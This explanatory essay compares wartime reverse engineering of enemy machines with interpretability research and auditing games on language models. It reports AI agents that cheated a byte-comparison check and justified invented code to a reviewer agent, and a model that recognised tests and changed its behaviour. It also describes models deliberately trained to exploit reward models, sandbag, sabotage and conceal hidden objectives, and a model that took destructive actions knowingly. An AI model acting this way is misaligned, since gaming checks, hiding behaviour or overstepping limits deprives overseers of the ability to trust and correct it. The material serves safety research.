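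The British had promised the Americans a four-rotor bombe by August or September 1942. When it became clear they would miss this date, the US Navy approved its own on 4 September. Turing inspected the design that winter and was not impressed. But on 28 May 1943 a prototype built by Joseph Desch's team at the National Cash Register Company found the settings for a submarine's message in twenty minutes. By the spring of 1944, 96 of these bombes were running, and the average delay in finding a day's settings had fallen to 12 hours. Once the settings were found, a translation of each message sent during the rest of the day was ready about twenty minutes after the submarine sent it.

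The response took nearly nine months to produce one result and about a year and a half to reach full strength. Dönitz had begun withdrawing his submarines from the North Atlantic on 22 May 1943, six days before the first successful run. The worst of the danger to the convoys had passed, but the bombes still had plenty of work because he sent the submarines elsewhere and the Allies kept hunting them.

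Colossus, an electronic machine designed by the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers, did similar work on Tunny from early 1944. It searched for the starting positions of wheels whose patterns the analysts already knew, reading the cipher text from punched tape at about 5,000 letters a second. Two of the regular wheels had 41 and 31 positions, which gives 1,271 combinations. Each combination took one pass of the tape, or about a second for a message of 5,000 letters, so Colossus could try them all in about 21 minutes.

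### Rebuilding games with AI

AI systems can now do much of the reconstruction, at least for software. A programmer writes source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine instructions that customers receive, discarding most of the names and all of the explanatory comments. Hobbyists who want to repair an old game or move it to a new computer try to write source code that would produce the same instructions. The strictest version, called matching decompilation, requires the compiled result to be identical to the original, down to the order of the instructions. Willison (2025) explains this in a note on the work of Chris Lewis, who rebuilds Nintendo 64 games.

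On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a website where people shared this work, announced that it was closing. Its administrator said that a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years, and that AI had made the work so much faster that it had broken up the community (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). The change came quickly. In an earlier post, *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis wrote that anyone relying solely on an AI agent would not get far. By December 2025 he was writing about how unexpectedly effective one had become. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) relays OpenAI's results on a set of tests with compiled programs, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 per cent at the first attempt, compared with 55.9 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

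AI accounts for only part of the time saved. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* notes that many of the game decompilations finished in 2026 built on five or six years of volunteers' work, and that the tools had also improved. AI often completed the last part of the work, where such projects used to stall.

The work suits automation because anyone can check it against the original. An agent writes a function, compiles it and compares the bytes with the original's. If they differ, it tries again, and it can repeat this for hours without a person judging the result. Codebreakers had a similar advantage, since only the right settings produced readable German.

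*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes what happened without such a check when Heumann and others set AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They covered about 80 per cent of the game, and their version started up, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong because the agents had invented some of the logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. The reviewer had let many of these changes through because the other agents had written comments justifying them.

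Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat this check. After three months, they had produced 99 per cent of the game's functions, and 83 per cent matched byte for byte. Some of the functions that didn't match may also be right, because code that does the same thing can compile to different bytes.

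As with copied machines, an exact match does not prove that anyone understands the original. Source code full of meaningless names can compile to the right bytes. Lewis therefore also wants code that a programmer of the time could plausibly have written, which a compiler cannot test. Heumann's agents had the opposite problem in the first month, when they produced a clear description that did not quite match the game they had been given.

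### Missing cases

The table probably understates how long a new effort would take, because teams that fail are less likely to write up their work. Suppose ten teams start, three finish within six months and seven give up. Someone who read only about the three would think six months was enough, but a new team would have only a three in ten chance of finishing by then. SIGABA is the only outright failure in the table, and it is there because American investigators searched captured German records to find out whether their own machine had been safe.

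Much of the evidence also comes from the organisations that did the work. Friedman reported on his own team, the CIA published the history of the Moscow radar, and the NSA published the histories of the typewriter bugs and the American bombes. They had records nobody else could see, but they chose which cases to release. Participants' claims need particular care. The head of the American bombe project told his sailors that the first successful run had "paid for the entire project" by leading to the sinking of three submarines. Wilcox writes that nobody can verify which submarines the message referred to. People on the losing side also had reasons to slant their accounts. For example, German codebreakers used Enigma's supposed strength to excuse their failure to break Typex.

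Intelligence services keep successes secret as well as failures. The public first learned in 1974 that Enigma had been broken, and the NSA's history of the typewriter bugs appeared 28 years after the bugs were discovered. If intelligence services keep their best recent work secret for as long, the table is weighted towards old machines and may understate what analysts can do today.

One reported failure would belong in the table if there were better evidence for it. According to WW2DB's *VT Radio Proximity Munitions Fuze*, the Germans captured a dump containing 20,000 American proximity fuzes for artillery shells during the Battle of the Bulge in the winter of 1944, but never recognised them because their engineers had already decided that such a device could not survive the shock of being fired from a gun. WW2DB is a popular history site. It lists no German records among its sources and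 does not specify who examined the fuzes, or whether anyone did. German engineers had worked on their own proximity fuzes since the 1930s, so they knew the idea, and the captured fuzes may never have reached them.

The Americans took the danger seriously enough to fit 200 jammers to their own bombers after the capture. The physicist Winfield Salisbury had earlier needed only two weeks to build a jammer that set the fuzes off about 4,000 feet from the target instead of 40. But Salisbury worked for the side that had designed the fuze. German engineers would have had to start from the specimens with less than five months of the war left, less time than they had needed to build a detector for H2S.

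## Where the comparison with neural networks holds and where it fails

These cases suggest a hopeful argument about AI, with three premises:

1. Analysts who were behind the makers of a machine often understood it well enough, and soon enough, for their work to be useful.
2. The conditions that let them do this also hold for people studying neural networks.
3. Those people will have enough time.

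If all three are true, people have a good chance of understanding AI systems more capable than themselves before anything goes badly wrong.

The record mostly supports the claim about past analysts. German engineers were flying a detector for the British H2S radar seven months after they found a set, and American codebreakers read Japanese diplomatic messages for nearly five years. But these analysts usually lacked one component or one design and were the builders' equals in most other ways. None of them was studying something that reasoned better than they did. The record is therefore good evidence that clever people can work out what other clever people have built, but much weaker evidence about harder cases, such as an AI that reasons better than the people studying it.

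### What complete access offers

The developers of an AI system have far better access to it than any wartime analyst had to an enemy machine. They have every weight and control the training. They can also copy the network, run it as often as they like, and change a single number to see what happens. A Bletchley analyst with this kind of access to Tunny could have set the wheels himself, enciphered a message of all zeros, and read the key from the output.

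*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Researchers do have better access to networks than to living things, but people designed only the training process and the arrangement of layers, and training produced the rest.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares a trained network to a compiled computer program. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, matches their parts like this:

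| Compiled program | Neural network |
| --- | --- |
| Machine instructions | Weights |
| Processor that runs them | Arrangement of the layers |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Feature |

The comparison suggests a way to understand a system with too many possible inputs to test. A picture of 10,000 black or white dots can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, so nobody can test a program on all of them. A reverse engineer instead reads the program's instructions, which are finite. A network's weights are also a finite description of everything it will do.

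However, the engineer can't understand the instructions without knowing what the variables stand for, such as x and y in the line y = x + 5. Programs usually keep one thing in each place in memory, which is convenient for programmers and processors. Units in a neural network often represent several things at once, so the researcher has to separate these features before she can understand what the network computes. Olah expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

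The number of features is also enormous. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei reports that Anthropic, which he runs, found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the company had found about 3 per cent at most. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a very long list. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this method on artificial data with known features, and it recovered only 9 per cent of them. The figure for a real model could be higher or lower, but it can't be measured because nobody has a list of the model's true features.

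### Working without a designer

Wartime analysts could also rely on what they shared with the designers. The Americans who used photographs of the Moscow missile radar's antennas to deduce how it worked knew that a long, narrow antenna produces a flat beam, whoever builds it. Engineers also tend to give each part of a machine its own job, which is why the German radar committee could consider swapping the modules of two H2S sets to find out which one made the better picture.

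Training does not have to keep a network's functions apart, and no law of physics determines how a network must represent French. Networks still have some structure people can follow. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the request for a capital to produce "Austin". But researchers had found only a small number of such pathways by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

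AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that a neural network's workings could be condensed into something a person can understand, because condensing them would discard the rare cases on which performance and safety depend. It quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. This is a good argument against expecting short explanations, but Olah did not expect them either. Engineers eventually understand programs far too long to keep in mind at once, but they can do so because programs divide into parts that they can understand separately.

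### The microprocessor

A test on a computer chip shows that complete access to a system is not enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon and mapped its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Their map was good enough to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation, and treated the games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

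They could check their results because engineers know how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful method would have led towards a description like this.

In one test they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain injuries. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any of another 186 stopped only one. Those 186 do simple jobs, such as helping to add, that one game happened to need, but someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

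Other methods found real patterns that explained little. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although they had no direct part in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. A statistical test for which regions influence which others found some true connections but missed an obvious one. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Both signals matter, but finding them explains almost nothing about how the chip computes.

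The researchers had a perfect copy of the chip's behaviour but no useful description of how it worked. The test was somewhat unfair to the methods, since they had only ten seconds of each game and did not control the instructions the chip was running. Jonas and Kording think such control would have helped a great deal, and people studying neural networks have it because they can choose every input. The two also write that they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained them. People studying a neural network often don't know what to look for.

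### The addition network

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, got much further with a small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7, just as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too.

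The researchers found that the network was turning numbers into angles. If P is the number of possible values, let w = 360°/P, so that the number *a* becomes the angle w*a*. The network's first step supplies the sine and cosine of the angles for both numbers. The next layers combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w*a* + w*b*) = cos w*a* · cos w*b* − sin w*a* · sin w*b*

sin(w*a* + w*b*) = sin w*a* · cos w*b* + cos w*a* · sin w*b*

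The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(w*a* + w*b* − w*c*) = cos(w*a* + w*b*) · cos w*c* + sin(w*a* + w*b*) · sin w*c*

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only when *c* is the right answer.

Suppose there are only five numbers, 0 to 4, and the sum is 3 + 4, which should give 2. Each step is 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. The cosine of the combined angle is (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and its sine is (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle for 2. The scores are then:

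| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers, the steps are so small that the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network widened this gap by doing the calculation five times, with the basic angle multiplied by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adding the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number just above it about −2.

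The researchers had good evidence that this was how the network worked. When they removed the five frequencies, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. They could also see the method taking shape in the weights before the network began to answer new sums correctly, while testing only the answers would have shown a sudden jump in accuracy.

A different network may not add in the same way. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a network that outputs its answers as images. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites earlier research on networks without attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. Some of those networks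 learned methods that do not depend on the trigonometric identities.

Nanda and colleagues also had the advantage of already knowing the mathematics. They could recognise sines and cosines in the weights because people worked out the trigonometric identities centuries ago. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that this way of breaking numbers into waves is specific to modular addition, so the discovery helps little with networks that do other things. A network more capable than its examiners may use ideas that nobody has had. Olah was uneasy about defining a feature as something meaningful to people because that definition leaves out any feature people don't understand.

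### Four hundred and thirty-two weights

Even a tiny network can be very hard to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's *AlgZoo* sets a strict standard for understanding these networks. A researcher must be able to work out a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, at least as efficiently as by testing it on random examples.

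ARC's researchers managed this easily for a network with ten weights that compares two numbers. They calculated from a few facts about the weights that it would be wrong about once in 13,000 times. Measuring that by testing would have taken tens of thousands of examples. They more or less managed it for a network with 32 weights, but failed on the next one they studied closely, which had 432. That network takes a list of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They worked out roughly what five of its sixteen units do, then used the same idea to design a somewhat larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But they could not match most of the trained network's units to those in their own, so they still could not explain it. Readers who took up the problem soon explained more of the units, though their first answers also fell short of the standard.

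A network's size is only part of what makes it hard to explain. The addition network had 14,464 weights (113 × 128) in its first step alone, yet it was easier to explain because its calculations followed a regular pattern. Nanda and colleagues also used a less demanding test. Developers can't count on a large model being as regular, and an approximate explanation may leave out the behaviour they are most worried about.

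### Artefacts and agents

Neither these small networks nor the machines of the Second World War could do anything about being studied. People sometimes interfered with the study of a machine. The Soviets could switch off their typewriter bugs while inspectors were in the area, but a person had to know about the inspectors and do it.

Those machines were artefacts, made by people no cleverer than the analysts. PURPLE's designers, for example, did not know how much progress Friedman's team was making. An advanced AI system may be an agent as well as an artefact. It may reason better than its examiners, notice that they are examining it and behave differently as a result. This is the most important difference from the historical cases, because the examiners can no longer assume that the system works the same way whether or not they are examining it.

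Something like this has already happened. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. The rate fell unexpectedly to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic's interpretability team then found a pattern of activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

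Tests of the model's outputs had given the wrong answer, and access to its internals partly corrected that answer. No interrogator has been able to directly reduce a prisoner's suspicion in this way. But the correction depended on finding the right internal pattern, which would have been harder if the model had represented its suspicion less obviously. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that models know someone is probably monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering.

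Control over training, which no wartime analyst had, also creates a risk that Bletchley did not face with Tunny. One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that using interpretability tools gives models an incentive to obscure what they are doing. Suppose a detector recognises nine out of ten forms of deception, and the developers retrain the model whenever it finds one. They stop when the detector finds nothing, but by then the model could be either honest or deceiving in the tenth way.

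### How far interpretability can go

Amodei thinks examiners have to look inside a model to detect deception, because a deceptive model can give them whatever answers they want. He hopes for something like an MRI scan that would be very likely to reveal many faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He was encouraged by an auditing game in which some teams used interpretability tools to help find a fault that colleagues had planted in a model.

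In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda explains why he no longer sees interpretability as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Existing tools miss things, and researchers can't tell how much because they have no correct answers to check against. Models also seem to contain many untidy special rules alongside the parts that people can understand. He considers proving a negative the hardest problem, since a researcher who finds no deceptive mechanism may have overlooked one. The American technician who inspected the Moscow embassy's typewriters in 1978 had this problem, because he X-rayed only the parts where he expected a bug to be. Nanda thinks tests of behaviour have equally serious faults, so he would combine them with interpretability and hope that one catches what the other misses.

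To get round the problem of proving a negative, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that published explanations accounted for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts they dealt with. Nanda doubted that the suggestion was practical, and added that parts which make sense separately might still do something unexpected together. A reader who had worked in neuroscience warned that easy access and quick experiments would not remove the basic problems that had held that field back, and the microprocessor study supports this warning.

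Readers also argued about whether the examiners' advantages could make up for weaker reasoning. One compared these advantages to a handicap in chess, where a person can beat a far stronger program that starts without its queen. But programmers have since trained a program to play without its queen, and it now beats strong players. An advanced AI would likewise have learned about a world that contains its examiners' tools, and it might not follow the rules. The readers could all accept that a large enough handicap would work, but they couldn't say how large it had to be.

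In late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer neural networks. It was disappointed with the field's results, including its own, and found that most existing methods worked poorly on large models carrying out long, complicated tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, expecting detectors built from their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It now chooses a specific problem with a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the work on Sonnet 4.5, where subtracting one pattern worked better than complicated techniques. Similarly, American engineers could counter the SA-2 missile's fuze and radar signals without explaining the whole system.

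*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal. Someone who fixes a model without knowing why the fix works won't know when it is about to stop working, and future AI systems may be very different from today's. British engineers had this problem in 1940, when they jammed a German bombing beam with the wrong audible note and learned of their mistake only after the raid on Coventry. The essay also describes progress since 2022, when researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a mechanism of more than two dozen components, each containing 64 channels. OpenAI researchers can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. But they train special models to be easy to read, and it is still uncertain how well the method will work on ordinary ones. The author admits that every existing technique scores zero on the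 strictest tests the field can devise.

A critic replied that no person could hold all the detail a large model contains, and that anyone who settles for less is already taking the pragmatic approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* takes the opposite side, objecting that judging interpretability tools by improvement on a chosen measure can crowd out understanding. Both sides want better ways of checking explanations. *Interpretability Is Becoming Increasingly Uninterpretable* argues that people can trust a complicated system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, because others have checked its results, but that the most important questions about a model's insides have no known answers to check against. By contrast, hobbyists who rebuild old games can compare their work with the original bytes, and codebreakers knew they were right when they could read the German.

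Pragmatic work has better evidence at present, because it has already corrected a misleading safety test, while no one has met a standard as strict as ARC's except in ARC's smallest examples. This is a reason to expect partial, useful results from interpretability, like most of those in the historical record, but it gives little reason to think that people will be able to certify a very capable model as honest.

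### Whether there is enough time

Amodei's own estimates leave too little time to develop interpretability before very powerful AI arrives. In April 2025 he bet that his diagnostic scan would exist within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), but he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan would come three to nine years after the AI. He suggested that export controls on chips could give the United States a one- or two-year lead over China, part of which it could spend on interpretability, but even two years would not close a three-year gap. He did say that partial progress would help, and Anthropic set the more modest goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

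Researchers also have to redo some of the work for each new model. A feature found in one model may be missing from the next, or spread across different units. Tools and experience carry over better, just as the codebreakers' knowledge of the older Japanese machine carried over when PURPLE replaced it.

A developer can delay its next model until researchers have finished studying the current one, whereas wartime analysts had no control over when the enemy replaced a machine. Delaying costs money, and it achieves less if a competitor goes ahead anyway.

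AI systems may also speed up the analysis. Nanda says he can't predict what would happen if enormous numbers of AI systems worked on interpretability. He thinks this could well happen before anyone builds an AI far smarter than people. These systems might examine every feature in a model, which no human team could do. But the people in charge would have to rely on reports from AI systems whose honesty they could not yet check.

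## Timed attempts to find out what a language model is doing

In an auditing game, one team gives a language model a hidden property, and other teams try to find out what it is without being told. This resembles reverse engineering a captured machine under a deadline, except that the first team knows the right answer and can check the others' findings against it. Since 2025 researchers have run enough of these games to compare methods, which nobody could do for the analysts who worked on PURPLE or the MiG-25.

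### A model trained to please its judge

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a person. Reward models make errors, and a language model can learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model the aim of exploiting such errors. They trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors and to keep quiet about doing so. The model also exploited errors that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as particular habits.

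Four teams investigated the model. Three could examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They looked for features in the activations that might reveal it, searched the data, and tried prompts meant to elicit it. The fourth team could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. The winners had several kinds of access at once, so the game could not show which kind mattered most. The task was also easier than finding a real fault would be, because the training data included invented documents describing the behaviour the teams were looking for. Finding them was like finding the designer's notes. A model that learns to exploit a reward model during ordinary training may have no such description in its data.

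### How a sparse autoencoder works

The teams looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, the method Anthropic had used to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet. At a given layer, the model's activations for one piece of text form a list of numbers, x. Researchers run the model on a lot of text, record x each time, and train the autoencoder, a small second network, on the recordings. It works in two steps.

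It first computes a much longer list of numbers, f₁ to fₘ, none of them negative. Each is the strength of one candidate feature, and most should be zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from them:

x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ + c

Each v is a fixed direction of length one, which belongs to one feature, and c is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing the strengths, to make this total as small as possible:

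|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets how heavily.

Suppose x has only two numbers, 3 and 4, and there are three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a total strength of 7, or as 5 times the third, with a total strength of 5. The penalty favours the latter. If activations near the third direction often occur in passages about cookery, the autoencoder will tend to learn a feature for them.

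The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers read the passages in which a feature is strongest and give it a label, which may be wrong. The list of features also leaves out anything in the activations that the reconstruction, x̂, fails to reproduce.

### Agents as auditors

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh repeatedly. An agent could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, the tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

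A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to stick to an early idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. If the attempts were independent and the combining agent always recognised the right answer, four attempts would be enough to reach 42 per cent, since 1 − 0.87⁴ is about 0.43, and ten would reach 75 per cent. So either the agents kept making the same mistakes, or the combining agent often failed to recognise the right answer.

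Bricken and colleagues found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. But they had developed their agents on the same game, which contained only one model.

They also built an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations at once, and it found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models. A reader of their article noticed that the three the agent missed included two of the more dangerous ones: deliberately doing poor research, and writing code that passed tests without solving the problem.

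### Fifty-six models

To compare tools, researchers needed many models with different hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen such behaviours to copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. One version flattered every user. Another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

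The researchers made four versions of each. They trained half the models on 3,000 sample conversations showing the behaviour and half on 40,000 invented documents describing it. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The weaker form of this training used only examples of concealing the behaviour, while the stronger form also penalised revealing it.

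The auditor was an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2025. It had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) and could then make ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers had it audit each model sixteen times with each of thirteen sets of tools, for more than 11,000 runs in all.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
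| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper | 58.0% |
| The model made to write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They work by taking the model out of its usual role, in which it has learned to hide the behaviour being investigated. For example, when the model that favoured Anthropic had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked there, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

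The three tools did better than conversation only when the agent had a helper, a second language model that wrote a varied set of prompts. In two-thirds of the runs in which the agent could have used text completion without a helper, it never tried.

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. The researchers fed each model 50 general questions, listed the strongest features at each position in the text, and used a language model to discard positions where the features had no common theme. In one group of models, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in eight of sixteen runs with this tool, compared with one of sixteen without it. With several other tools, it found the bias in fourteen or fifteen. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming contests. This was an excellent clue, but the agent kept asking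 general questions about puzzles and code.

The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on which tool it used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models taught by documents with the weaker secrecy training. On models taught by demonstration with the stronger secrecy training, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examine a model's internals raised the success rate on the easiest group but, on average, slightly lowered it across all the models with the stronger secrecy training.

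In the first game, Marks and colleagues had taught their model about its objective through documents, the method that later proved easiest to audit. A fault that arose by accident would probably have no documents behind it, and Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that it would also leave fainter traces in the network than a behaviour somebody planted in one short burst of training. The low figures are therefore probably the better guide to real faults. But much stronger agents now exist, and they may be better at turning a clue into the right question.

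In another game, published in December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly at a task. Questioning the models from outside was not enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

### Five models in two hours

Anthropic has also tested a version of the audit it runs on its own new models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. Samuel Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, was asked to say which were which without knowing how any of them had been trained.

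An automated agent first held about 2,100 test conversations and wrote reports. Bowman then had two hours and identified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do one time in 32. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model.

Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intention, and its notes on individual conversations were nearly always right. But it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained other kinds of odd behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most alarming scores.

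An important limitation is that nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, which made them easier to catch. Treutlein and colleagues say that subtler sabotage, or a model that could tell when it was being audited, would be a harder test. But the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made this game harder than necessary.

### Tracing a single answer

None of these audits explains how a model arrives at an answer. Circuit tracing is an attempt to do so, one prompt at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

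The researchers first trained a replacement for part of the model, built from features that people can label, in much the same way as a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in the network, while the replacement approximates what the model's units compute from one layer to the next, so it also shows how features affect each other. The researchers then ran a prompt through it and added correction terms wherever it departed from the original. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. A feature's direct effect on a later one is then its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. The researchers drew these effects as a graph, removed the weak ones and grouped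 similar features by hand. Finally, they suppressed features in the original model to check that its output changed as they expected from the graph.

The model calculated 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the answer, the other determined that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, and it did not match the calculation they had traced. Asking a model about its methods is therefore a poor substitute for examining its calculations.

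The method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Anthropic said at the time that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. The sabotage audit had 2,100 conversations. Analyzing that many prompts at three hours each would take one person more than three years of full-time work, and at the same success rate, about 1,575 would remain unexplained.

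The tools have improved since then. In May 2025 Anthropic helped release free software that draws the graphs for models with public weights. That July, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, extended the method to the step that determines which earlier words the model draws on. The first version had held that step fixed. Even with both changes, somebody still has to interpret the graph.

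### What developers have found inside new models

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 4a* of an online summary of the card, researchers regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of this. *Section 4b* describes how Anthropic also used sparse autoencoder features to watch for deception during training.

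Anthropic found something similar in a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. In its card for the model, Anthropic concludes from the model's activations that it was aware of crossing a line as it did so. This matters because a developer would correct a knowing violation differently from a careless mistake. But the conclusion depends on the features being labeled accurately, and a feature that is active when a model breaks a rule may also be active when it merely reads about rules.

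OpenAI puts more weight on behaviour, at least judging by the account of its methods in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). It runs fixed tests, monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misconduct. None of these methods necessarily involves examining activations.

The time available for such work can be short. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing for Mythos Preview before its own staff could use the model as an agent. An audit like Bowman's might fit into 24 hours if the automated conversations ran quickly, but tracing more than a handful of answers by hand would not.

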